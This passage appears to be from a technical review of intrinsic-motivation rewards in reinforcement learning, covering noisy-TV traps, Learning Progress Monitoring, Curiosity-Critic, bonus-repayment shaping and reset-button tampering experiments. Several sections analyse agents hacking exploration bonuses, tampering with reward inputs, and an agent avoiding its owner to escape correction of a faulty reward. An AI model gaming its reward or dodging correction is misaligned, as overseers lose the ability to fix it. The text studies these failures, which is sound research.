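The reachability agents did better than the ICM agent with the TV on. But scores also fell for the agents in the first and last rows, which could not earn a bonus from the screen. When the static changed on an action, the agent with no bonus lost 64% of its score, close to the ICM agent's 68%, and the agent rewarded for map cells lost 31%. Much of the damage must therefore come from something other than the bonus, probably from static in the picture that the agent steers by. Without the no-bonus agent for comparison, the ICM agent's whole loss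 would look like reward hacking.

An agent can still exploit the reachability bonus if the comparison network misjudges static as far away. With the settings Savinov and colleagues used in these mazes, the bonus is at most 0.015 per step. An agent that got the maximum bonus this way on all 1,800 steps of an episode would earn 27 points, about as much as the agent with the pre-trained network earned from reaching the goal when there was no TV. It could do the same in the next episode, because the memory starts empty.

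### Estimating how much of the error is noise

The remaining repairs try to separate reducible from irreducible error directly. Ensemble disagreement, which Pathak and two co-authors proposed in 2019, trains several models *f<sub>i</sub>* and pays for the variance of their predictions:

$$r_{int} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big[f_i(x_t, a_t)\big]$$

On static, every model should end up predicting the average picture, so their predictions will agree even though they are all wrong about each frame. If each model averages *n* samples of its own, the expected disagreement is the noise variance divided by *n*, which shrinks as *n* grows.

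With a fixed step size, the reward for disagreement between models may not fade. Models that take steps of size 0.1 towards separate random samples keep moving, as the estimates in the one-state testbed did, and their disagreement settles at about 5% of the noise variance. If simple learners of this kind all train on the same samples in the same order, they move together and the leftover reward disappears. But models that are too similar can agree on a wrong answer, and then the agent earns nothing for correcting it. In Hou and colleagues' Mountain Car test, the coverage of an agent with the disagreement reward fell by a third when it had the noise control.

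Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a single network that predicts both the next observation and how noisy it will be. The reward, averaged over the *D* numbers in an observation, is the squared error minus the predicted variance:

$$r_{int} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big((x_j - \hat x_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma_j^2\Big)$$

For a single pixel with average squared error *e*, training chooses the variance *s* that minimises

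$$\frac{e}{2s} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log s$$

The minimum is at *s* = *e*/λ, so the reward settles at *e*(1 − η/λ). With η and λ both set to 1, noise eventually yields no reward. With η = 1 and λ = 2, it would continue to yield a reward of *e*/2.

A second weakness follows from the same calculation, because the error *e* includes everything the network can't predict yet, whether or not it could learn to. If the variance estimate adapts faster than the prediction, the network treats a learnable surprise as noise and the reward for it disappears.

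Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image of a 0, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward from a network trained on plain squared error stayed larger for the random digits, while the new reward became equal for both. In gridworlds of four and six rooms, agents with either reward explored about equally well without a TV. When the agents could trigger a TV, only those with the new reward explored much.

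*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) takes the noise out after the event. Once the agent has seen the outcome, a network summarises its unpredictable part as *z*, and the model predicts again with *z* as an extra input. At its core, the reward is the error that remains:

$$r_{int} = \lVert f(x_t, a_t, z_{t+1}) - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Suppose a door always leads to the same hall, but the hall has random wallpaper each time. The summary *z* should contain the wallpaper and leave out the hall. The method therefore trains *z* to carry no information about the earlier observation and action, since otherwise *z* could copy the whole outcome and the agent would never earn a reward. This is hard to get right, because the agent is still rewarded for noise if *z* misses part of the wallpaper, and it loses the reward for a real discovery if *z* includes the hall. The paper tests the method in a gridworld with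 several kinds of randomness and in Atari games.

Caron and colleagues mention a much cruder fix that needs no estimate of noise, which is to shrink the weight on the intrinsic reward over time. This ends the intrinsic reward from unexplored rooms as well as from the TV.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Current work has returned to Schmidhuber's idea of paying for improvement. Hou and colleagues call their version Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM. It uses a dynamics model *f*, which predicts the next observation, and an error model *g*, which predicts how large the error of the previous version of *f* would have been. The reward is the difference between that estimate and the current error:

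$$r_{int} = g(x_t, a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}\big(x_{t+1},\, f(x_t, a_t)\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared error over all the numbers in the observation. The method runs in a loop:

1. The agent acts, and *f*'s log error on the result goes into a queue that holds only the most recent entries.
2. The agent receives the reward, or zero if the queue isn't full yet.
3. After a fixed number of steps, both networks retrain, *f* on the stored observations and *g* on the errors in the queue.

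The queue holds errors that *f* made before retraining, so *g* still describes the old model afterwards. If retraining halves the error on a learnable screen, the reward on the next visit is log 2, or about 0.69. The reward on static averages zero.

Graves and colleagues found that prediction gain is biased upwards because the model has just trained on the sample used to test it. LPM's reward avoids this bias by measuring the current error on an observation that *f* has not trained on yet, but this makes the reward fluctuate. For a single number with normally distributed noise, the log squared error has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so individual rewards on noise are often large, whether positive or negative. In a colour image of 160 by 120 pixels, with independent noise in every value, the fluctuations average out and the standard deviation falls to about 0.006.

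#### The guarantees

Hou and colleagues assume that the likelihood of the data depends on the model only through its mean squared error, and that the updated model is the one that fits the data best. Under these assumptions, they prove that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a constant *c*, and that if either the reward or the information gain is zero, so is the other. When the noise is normally distributed, *c* is half the number of data points, so for a given information gain, the lower bound on the reward falls as the batch grows.

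They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, meaning that the two rise together, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Take a learner with four equally likely models and *c* = 1. Suppose one batch of data gives two of the models an error of 1 and the other two an error of 10,000. The reward is half of log 10,000, or 4.6, and the information gain is about 1 bit. Another batch gives one model an error of 1 and the other three an error of 100. The reward is then 3.5, and the information gain is about 1.8 bits. Both batches satisfy the theorem, but the one with the higher reward has the lower information gain.

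To rule out exploitation of a noisy TV, a designer needs an upper bound, rather than a lower bound, on the reward an agent can earn while learning almost nothing from the data. The theorem provides an upper bound only when the information gain is exactly zero.

Hou and colleagues present a second theorem to show that the error model *g* is necessary. A simpler method would keep a copy of the old model and compare its error with the new model's on the same observation. They argue that this difference can be negative even when the learner has gained information. But their proof requires the old model to fit the data better than the updated one, which can't happen if the updated model is the best fit, as they recommend. The error model may still help in practice, but this proof doesn't show that it is necessary.

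#### The tests

On the handwritten digits, LPM's rewards for predictable and random images both reached zero after about 150 training steps. The variance-subtracting reward of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps, and until then it differed between the two kinds of image.

The next test used a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit. It had three versions: a quiet one, one with a wall of flickering static, and one in which standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Over ten runs, agents with LPM visited 1,434 places with the static wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than agents with any other method. In the quiet maze, the reported figures favor EDT, which rewards distance in time from remembered observations. Agents with EDT visited 1,276 places, while LPM's reported average implies about 1,269. Hou and colleagues nevertheless write that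 LPM led in all three versions.

In Mountain Car they divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited, over five runs:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise control |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME (a learned distance between states) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
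| Predicted variance subtracted | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Features that predict actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Adding noise reduced LPM's coverage the least. However, four of the other six rewards led to better coverage than LPM without noise, and with noise, LPM's lead over ensemble disagreement is smaller than the uncertainty from five runs. Subtracting predicted variance led to low coverage even without noise, which fits the weakness described above, where the network treats learnable errors as noise.

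The noise control also freezes the car, so an agent that used it by accident would explore less, whatever its reward. The table doesn't include an agent that chooses actions at random, which would help show how much of each drop is due to accidental freezing.

Hou and colleagues added two idle actions to Atari games that replace the screen with a random photograph. LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. With these actions available, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score in the ordinary version of Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero in the noisy version.

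### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang start from a more ambitious reward. After every update, they want to pay the agent for the improvement on everything it has ever seen. Computing this directly would mean re-testing the model on its whole history at each step. But if later rewards count in full, the sum simplifies. Let $e_k(\theta)$ be the error of a model with parameters θ on the agent's *k*-th observation, and let θ<sub>t</sub> be the parameters at step *t*. Then

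$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\sum_{k\le t}\big[e_k(\theta_t) - e_k(\theta_{t+1})\big] = \sum_{k=0}^{T}\big[e_k(\theta_k) - e_k(\theta_{T+1})\big]$$

For each observation, the intermediate errors cancel and leave the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training. The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it:

$$r_{int} = e_t(\theta_t) - \text{critic}(x_t, a_t)$$

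On static, the critic should learn that the error will never fall, and the reward should drop to zero. With the critic fixed at zero, the formula becomes the ordinary prediction-error reward.

Bhaskara and Wang train the critic on the model's error just after each update, measured on the same observation. If the critic's output equaled the current average of these errors, the average reward would be the error before the update minus the error after it. This is the one-step improvement on a sample the model has just trained on, which Graves and colleagues found that noise inflates. So the critic's advantage probably comes more from smoothing and from sharing what it learns between similar cells than from estimating the final error.

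Bhaskara and Wang tested the agent on the grid of 900 cells. Half the cells had a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half had a new random pattern at each visit. The agent took 35,000 steps in each of five runs. They then measured the model's error on all 450 learnable cells, regardless of which cells the agent had visited.

| Reward | Final error | Late time in learnable half |
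|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| RND on pictures | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None, random moves | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on positions | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Critic, one value per cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| True noise level subtracted | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The critic network performed almost as well as the version that knew the true noise level. Random moves were hard to beat because the agent started next to the learnable half and no walls blocked it. Bhaskara and Wang expect random moves to do much worse in a maze.

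Where an agent spends its time isn't enough to tell how much it has learned. The agent rewarded for visit counts spent more time among learnable cells late in the run than the random agent did, yet its error was more than twice as large. The agent rewarded for one-step improvement and the agent with a critic value per cell spent the same share of time there but ended with very different errors. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result of visit counts to time wasted among the random cells, but the random agent wasted more time there. The order of the visits may matter, since a network can lose one pattern while it trains on others.

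The noise in this grid is also unusually easy to subtract. Every pixel is 0 or 1, and the best prediction is 0.5, so the prediction is off by exactly 0.5 for each pixel. The total error is 7.07 on every visit, so the critic only has to learn a constant. Its estimate came within 5% of this value after 400 steps.

### Gaming an estimate of progress

LPM and Curiosity-Critic both depend on an estimate of what the error was or will be. The tests by Hou and colleagues and by Bhaskara and Wang used noise that behaved the same way throughout, not agents that could gain reward from mistakes in the estimate. The possibilities below follow from the formulas.

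The simplest problem comes from clipping negative rewards to zero. Bhaskara and Wang do this on the grounds that the error can't really be below the noise level, so a negative value must be an artefact. But clipping leaves the positive artefacts in place. Suppose the noise is one normally distributed number with variance 1, and both the model and the critic are perfect. The average error is 0.80, with individual errors above and below it. The rewards would average zero without clipping, but with it they average 0.24 per step for as long as the agent watches, so the noisy TV attracts the agent again. This problem didn't show up in the grid because the errors there hardly vary.

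Lag is less dangerous if negative rewards count. Suppose an agent with LPM can switch a TV between strong and weak static, with variances 100 times apart, and neither network can see the setting. After strong static, *g* predicts a large error, so the agent earns log 100, or 4.6, for each step of weak static until the next update. To repeat this, the agent has to watch strong static while *g* predicts the small error of weak static, and it loses 4.6 on each of those steps. Over time the gains and losses cancel. If a designer clipped negative rewards to zero, an agent that split its time evenly between the settings would earn about 1.15 per step.

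When the material is learnable, a lag makes the agent receive reward for the same improvement more than once. If *g* describes the model from five updates ago instead of one, the agent receives reward for each improvement about five times, but the reward still stops when learning stops.

Bhaskara and Wang argue that the critic's mistakes correct themselves. If the critic underestimates the noise in some place, the agent keeps returning there, and every visit gives the critic another example to learn from. This works when the noise stays the same, but not when it keeps changing in ways the critic can't detect.

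Forgetting is harder to rule out. In the forget-and-relearn cycle described earlier, the error on a task rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and then falls back. If the critic's estimate stays at 0.2, each return to the forgotten task gives a reward of 0.6, so a hundred returns give 60. The cancellation in the derivation doesn't prevent this, because each visit adds another rewarded entry to the history. If the critic adapted, the reward would fall to the improvement from each single update, which is still positive.

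With LPM, the result depends on which network forgets. The agent is somewhere else while the error rises, so it receives no penalty then. If *g* still predicts the old, low error when the agent returns, the first visit lowers the agent's reward by log 4, or about 1.39, and relearning adds the same amount back. However, *g* trains only on a short queue of recent errors, 100 entries in the maze experiment. If it has forgotten the task too and happens to predict a high error, there is no penalty and the agent gains 1.39 in every cycle.

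LPM's logarithm also makes reward hacking possible without noise or forgetting. Reducing an error from 1 to 0.001 gives a reward of 6.9. Reducing it from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 gives 9.2, although that improvement is too small to notice. An agent could earn reward by facing a blank wall while its model perfects a prediction that was already good enough. Adding a small constant to the error before taking the logarithm would limit this reward.

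### What a planted trap can show

The exploit works if an agent with the intrinsic reward stays with planted noise and a matching agent without that reward doesn't. The scores in Savinov and colleagues' mazes show that this comparison is essential.

We can infer little about other environments from the size of the effect, because it depends on how strong the researchers make the noise, how close they place it to the starting point and how easily they let the agent trigger it. A reward that works with one kind of noise may fail with another, and the constant error in Bhaskara and Wang's grid is an especially mild kind.

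Experiments with a planted source of randomness also can't show how often agents meet such sources in unmodified tasks. Savinov and colleagues found one by accident, through the agent that kept firing at walls. Burda and colleagues built their TV because they had not seen the problem in any of their experiments on games.

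## Measurements on ordinary tasks with no planted trap

If an agent does worse with an intrinsic reward than without one, it may be distracted or it may be hacking the reward. A distracted agent spends part of its training pursuing the intrinsic reward and learns the task late, but its final policy still does the task well. An agent that hacks the reward settles on a policy that earns less task reward than a good task policy would, but more task and intrinsic reward combined. Lidayan and colleagues define reward hacking this way, by the behaviour the agent converges to.

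A low score at the end of training could mean that the agent was distracted or that it hacked the intrinsic reward. More training would help a distracted agent but not one that hacks. If the final policy earns less of both the intrinsic reward and the task reward, training has failed instead.

Intrinsic rewards can distract agents even in games with no planted trap. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents rewarded for novelty stayed close to deadly skulls because dangerous moments are rare and so stay novel, a behaviour the researchers called "dancing with skulls". *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions a hobby project in which an agent playing Pokémon had a similar problem with the game's animated bushes. These anecdotes show that the problem occurs, but they don't measure how much a typical bonus changes behaviour.

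### Three bonuses in five small worlds

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, tried to measure this in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent sees a 7-by-7 patch of tiles and receives a reward only when it completes the task, with more for finishing sooner. They used five tasks:

- **Empty:** cross an empty room to the far corner.
- **DoorKey, small and large:** pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room.
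- **FourRooms:** find a goal placed at random in one of four connected rooms.
- **RedBlueDoors:** open a red door, then a blue one.

Most earlier studies used tasks that an agent can't learn without a bonus, so they had no normal behaviour to compare with. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues chose tasks they expected an agent to learn without a bonus, but none of their agents learned the large DoorKey task without one.

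They tested three bonuses. State Count is the 1/√N novelty reward, where N counts visits to a state over all of training. Max Entropy rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. ICM is the prediction-error method from the TV experiments. They trained ten agents for each combination of task and bonus, and ten per task with no bonus.

The bonuses often helped. Without a bonus, two of the ten agents failed on small DoorKey and two failed on RedBlueDoors. With State Count or ICM, all ten learned RedBlueDoors. On large DoorKey, four of the ten State Count agents succeeded, while all the Max Entropy and ICM agents failed. On FourRooms, however, all three bonuses lowered the average return, though State Count lowered it only slightly.

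To compare behaviour, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues let each trained agent act for 5,000 steps on each of ten maps and counted the steps it spent on each tile. The divergence between two agents is

$$\frac{1}{5000}\sum_{i,j}\lvert S_{ij} - S'_{ij}\rvert$$

where S<sub>ij</sub> and S′<sub>ij</sub> are the two agents' counts for one tile. It runs from 0, when the counts match, to 2, when the agents share no tiles. Half of the divergence is the share of time that the agents spend differently, so a value of 0.40 means 20%. The table gives each bonus's divergence from the agents with no bonus, with its weight β in brackets:

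| Bonus | Small DoorKey | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Count | 0.40 (1) | 0.42 (0.01) | 0.62 (1) | 0.50 (1) |
| Max Entropy | 0.43 (0.001) | 0.77 (0.00005) | 0.84 (0.00001) | 0.99 (0.000001) |
| ICM | 0.31 (0.1) | 0.27 (0.01) | 0.76 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.000001) |

Agents with any of the bonuses moved differently from agents without one, even on tasks that both could solve. On small DoorKey, State Count agents took several routes to the key, and they and the Max Entropy agents still visited the edges of the map at the end of training. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that this may be reward hacking. On Empty, State Count agents also kept using a variety of paths.

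However, the weights make it hard to attribute these differences to the bonuses. On RedBlueDoors, the Max Entropy bonus has a weight of one millionth. The entropy of six actions is at most about 1.8, so with the study's discount factor of 0.99, the discounted bonuses over a whole run total at most 0.00018. By the limit worked out earlier, an agent that maximised the combined reward could lose at most that much task return. Yet the Max Entropy agents settled on a poor policy that seemed to ignore the blue door. If the code applies the weight as the paper describes, this was a training failure rather than reward hacking.

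The ICM bonus had the same tiny weight on RedBlueDoors, so those agents trained almost as if they had no bonus. They still diverged from the no-bonus agents by 0.77, so training the same agent twice from different random starting points might produce a similar divergence. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues don't compare two such runs, and without that comparison it's unclear how much of State Count's divergence of 0.50 comes from the bonus.

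A high divergence isn't necessarily bad either. On Empty, the agents with no bonus sometimes made extra turns, and the agents with bonuses found better routes. On RedBlueDoors, the State Count and ICM agents came closer to the ideal route than the no-bonus agents did.

The researchers also tuned the weights by hand for each task. If they rejected weights that made agents play badly, the study measures only the distortion left after tuning. A designer who guessed the weight could see more distortion.

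FourRooms is the study's best evidence of harm, since agents with Max Entropy or ICM explored too much within rooms and often missed the goal. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it could equally be distraction, because training was short. The settings they list imply about 2 million steps per agent, although the paper elsewhere gives 10 million and 20.48 million. Their protocol comes from *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025), which trained agents for 40 million steps. Rewards on FourRooms reached about 0.9 in that earlier study, compared with about 0.6 in the later one, though Kayal and colleagues may have used a single fixed map.

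### Sixty-one Atari games

An older comparison covers far more tasks but reports only scores. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares agents trained on 61 Atari games with and without the RND novelty bonus, using the same bonus weight in every game. The probability that an agent trained with the bonus outscored one trained on the game score alone was 49%, with a confidence interval of 46% to 52%. The bonus made no clear difference across all the games, although it helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge and hurt in James Bond.

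Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to distraction. They give the example of an agent that could collect task reward at the top of a map but instead follows a corridor at the bottom, where everything is new. They built a version in which objects in the corridor changed position every episode, and agents with the bonus did worse than agents without it. But that environment contains a planted distraction, and the Atari scores don't distinguish distraction from hacking, because a slow learner and an agent that prefers the bonus both finish with low scores. In James Bond, a larger bonus weight raised the score, so an excessive bonus can't be the whole explanation.

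Their solution, called EIPO, trains two policies. One maximises the game score alone, and the other maximises

$$(1+\alpha)\,r_{ext} + r_{int}$$

The algorithm raises α, which makes the bonus matter less, if the second policy scores lower than the first in the game, and lowers α if it scores higher. EIPO had a 65% probability of improving on the game score alone. It also had a 59% probability of beating a simpler method that shrinks the bonus on a fixed schedule, so adjusting the weight to each game was useful.

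EIPO doesn't guarantee a good final policy. Ideally, the algorithm would require the second policy to match the best possible game score, but that score is unknown, so it compares the second policy with the score-only policy it has trained so far. If both policies are poor, α need not rise. The gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with ICM.

### Paying the bonus back

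A different approach leaves the bonus in place but takes it back later in the same episode. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, call their version potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM. The agent receives each bonus F<sub>t</sub> as usual until the last step T, when it receives

$$F'_T = -\sum_{n=0}^{T-1} \frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,T-n}}$$

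Dividing each bonus by the discount factor γ once for every step left in the episode makes the deduction at the end cancel the bonus exactly after discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 received 100 steps before the end leads to a deduction of 0.027 on the last step. The discounted total of bonuses and deductions is zero for every policy, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. This extends the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues to bonuses that depend on the agent's whole history. The proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions, so it doesn't cover most empowerment rewards.

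Forbes and colleagues delay the penalty that cancels the bonus until the end of the episode, so that the bonus can guide exploration in the meantime. The method is useful only because an agent learns from the immediate reward long before it learns to connect that reward with the later penalty. An agent that had already learned the connection would have no reason to pursue the bonus.

Delaying the repayment until the last step can leave the agent with a small reward at every earlier step and a large penalty at the end. The agent may then at first learn to avoid ending the episode, even when the episode ends at the goal. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each reward before the last step, so that typical rewards and the final repayment are both close to zero.

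Generalised reward matching, or GRM, lets the designer choose when the agent repays. In its simplest form, the agent repays each bonus after D steps:

$$F'_t = F_t - \frac{F_{t-D}}{\gamma^D}$$

Any bonuses not yet subtracted are subtracted on the last step. If D is longer than the episode, this method is the same as PBIM, and if D is 0, there is no bonus. Forbes and colleagues prove that the general form of GRM can express every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies.

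They tested both methods on small DoorKey with a bonus of β/n for the nth visit to a tile. The counts reset every episode, so the bonus did not fade over training. Such a bonus can make it worthwhile for the agent to delay reaching the goal. Suppose the agent is about to reach a goal worth 1 and has visited its current tile n times. Waiting one step reduces the goal's discounted value by 1 − γ and earns a bonus of β/(n + 1). With γ = 0.995 and β = 0.025, the loss is 0.005, so waiting is worthwhile when n is 3 or less. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.005, the loss is 0.01 and the bonus is at most 0.0025, so waiting is never worthwhile.

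The table shows how many steps the trained agents needed per episode. The repayment methods are the normalised versions unless marked otherwise.

| Bonus | γ = 0.99, β = 0.005 | γ = 0.995, β = 0.02 | γ = 0.995, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | not learned | not learned |
| Never repaid | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end (PBIM) | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Repaid at the end, not normalised | 37.1 | not learned | not learned |
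| Repaid after 10 steps | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

This is the clearest case of hacking on an ordinary task. The agents that kept their bonus solved the task, but where waiting was worthwhile they took about 24 steps more than agents whose bonus was subtracted after ten steps. The difference almost disappeared where waiting was never worthwhile. The largest bonus also distracted the agents that kept it. They needed about 6.1 million training steps to converge, compared with 1.2 million for agents whose bonus was subtracted after ten steps.

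Even so, the hacking was mild, and the agents with no bonus never learned the task at γ = 0.995. Forbes and colleagues also seem to have trained only one agent per setting, on 16 copies of the task at once, so their data don't show how much results vary between training runs.

Forbes and colleagues' second task mainly shows distraction. The agent has to walk along a cliff to a goal 13 steps away, and it can easily learn this without a bonus. They gave RND a weight of 1,000 and slowed its learning so that the bonus would not fade. Agents without a bonus found the best path in about 500 episodes, while agents with RND needed about 4,000 to reach similar rewards. All three normalised methods that later subtract the bonus prevented most of the delay. Without normalisation, agents whose bonus was subtracted after ten steps were still taking the longest paths at the end of training, although this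 method has the same guarantee.

### Where repayment fails

*Minding Motivation* also tested GRM with each of its three bonuses, with mixed results. In FourRooms, Max Entropy with GRM was the only combination that didn't lower the average return. State Count agents with GRM didn't go near the goal on the FourRooms map the researchers chose for close study. On large DoorKey, six of ten State Count agents succeeded with GRM and four without it, a difference too small to mean much. GRM slowed learning on small DoorKey, and on RedBlueDoors it reduced the number of successful State Count agents from ten to seven.

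If GRM brought agents back to the behaviour they would have had without a bonus, it should have lowered the divergence. It did so in five of the 12 combinations in the earlier table and raised it in seven. This doesn't contradict the proof that GRM leaves the best policies unchanged, because an agent may not find one of them in the time available. The State Count comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GRM, because the researchers cut the bonus weight from 1 to 0.05 in FourRooms and to 0.1 in RedBlueDoors when they added GRM.

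PBIM and GRM, which give a bonus and subtract it later, have worse problems when episodes are long. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both on Montezuma's Revenge with RND. Agents with PBIM never scored a point. The amount subtracted grows exponentially with the delay, so with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 received 1,000 steps before the end of an episode leads to a penalty of about 232 at the end. GRM worked best with a delay of one step, but its scores were still significantly lower than those of RND alone.

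They also tried shrinking the bonus to zero by the halfway point of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell quickly as the bonus neared zero and never recovered. If hacking had been the main problem, scores should have risen when the bonus disappeared, so the agents probably still needed it.

The new method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter the agent's choice. It estimates the task reward and the bonus separately for each action. If an action is worse than the agent's average for the task, the combined reward must also rank it below average. For example, if an action's estimated task reward is 2 below average and its estimated bonus is 5 above, ADOPS cuts the bonus by slightly more than 3. An action that is at least average for the task must stay at least average in the combined reward. Because ADOPS doesn't subtract earlier bonuses later in the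 episode, long episodes don't cause huge penalties.

The estimates are poor early in training, so one version phases the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs, that version scored higher than RND alone (p = 0.038). This is weak evidence, because Forbes and colleagues tested three versions and only one clearly beat RND. The comparison also doesn't show that the RND agents were hacking, since a higher score could equally come from faster learning.

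The proofs behind these corrections assume conditions that deep learning systems may not meet. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists replay buffers (stored experience that the agent trains on again), learned value estimates and reward normalisation among the features that determine whether such guarantees hold. Suppose, for example, that the code normalises each bonus by dividing it by a running estimate of its typical size, and that this estimate halves before the code subtracts the bonus again. If the code stores the raw bonus and rescales it when subtracting, it subtracts twice what the agent received, and the total is no longer zero.

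## Experiments in which the agent can reset its own reward signal

On ordinary tasks the agent acts on the game and can't change the code that computes its reward. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out that the standard framework for reinforcement learning assumes this separation. It may not hold for a deployed agent, which could influence its human supervisors or the program that calculates its reward. Two studies from November 2026 gave agents with intrinsic rewards a simple way to tamper with the reward signal, a button that resets it.

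### Changing the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains that program. It tampers with the inputs if it changes only the information the program receives. A cleaning robot could do the first by rewriting its code so that dirty floors score well, and the second by covering its camera. Farming is neither kind of tampering, because it leaves the reward process intact. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), which studies models that grade their own answers, also separates interference with the measurement from other reward hacking.

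In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its owner wants only diamonds in the goal area. One tile sets the reward for rocks and another sets the reward for diamonds. Stepping on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. The best policy for an ordinary agent is to set both values to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

One defence, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber, is to make the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the tiles. But this can also lead the agent to resist correction of a faulty reward function. Suppose the tiles start out favouring rocks, and a visit to the owner would correct them. If the agent foresees the correction, it avoids the owner and goes on collecting rocks. If it instead plans as if its reward function will never change, it has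 no reason to avoid the owner and ends up collecting diamonds.

This analysis covers what a perfect planner has reason to do. Training can produce something else.

### A reward with a ceiling

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, and picking up an object or changing a door brings the matching need down to zero. The agent's drive D is the sum of the three squared needs, and its reward is the fall in drive:

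$$r_{int} = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent earns a reward of about 0.25 for picking up a key at the start, and it loses a little reward at every step while the needs grow.

The agent also has an action that normally does nothing in these tasks. In half of the comparison, Metoyer turned this action into a reset button that sets all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, because the button changes the needs that the reward function uses as inputs but not the function itself. Pressing it on the first step earns the full 0.75.

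After that, the agent can't get ahead by pressing. The reward telescopes, so without discounting the total over an episode of T steps is

$$r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1} = 0.75 - D_T$$

With discounting, the total reward is 0.75 minus a weighted average of the drive's values after each step. The drive is never negative, so the total can't exceed 0.75 with or without discounting. Each later press only returns the reward the agent lost while its needs were growing.

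Metoyer then checked whether solving the task earns more than this. An agent that fails gets no task reward, so its total return is at most 0.75. An agent that succeeds after *t* of T allowed steps gets 1 − 0.9*t*/T on top of its intrinsic reward. Metoyer computed the shortest solution for 200 random layouts of each task. When the agent had a reset button, every layout had a solution that returned at least 1.46 after discounting. In the best of these solutions, the agent pressed the button once or twice and then finished the task.

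Metoyer made this calculation after the experiments. It assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 patch. The limited view probably doesn't matter much, because agents with the same view and no button learned to solve the task in about 20 steps, and their policy would work just as well with an unused button present.

The reward is also close to potential-based shaping. If the potential is minus the drive, the two differ at each step by only 1 − γ times the next drive, which here is 1% of that drive. Apart from this difference and the needs left over at the end, the reward should not affect which policy is best.

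### Results with and without the button

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) for 2 million steps per run. Runs differed in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the network's starting weights. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

PPO estimates each action's advantage, or how much better it turned out than expected, and usually rescales the advantages in each small batch to a common scale. Metoyer trained agents with and without this rescaling on DoorKey, with an 8-by-8 grid, and on KeyCorridorS3R1, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

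| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved without button | Solved with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | no | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | no | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridorS3R1 | 1/160 | yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it. Agents with the button picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and usually wandered until time ran out.

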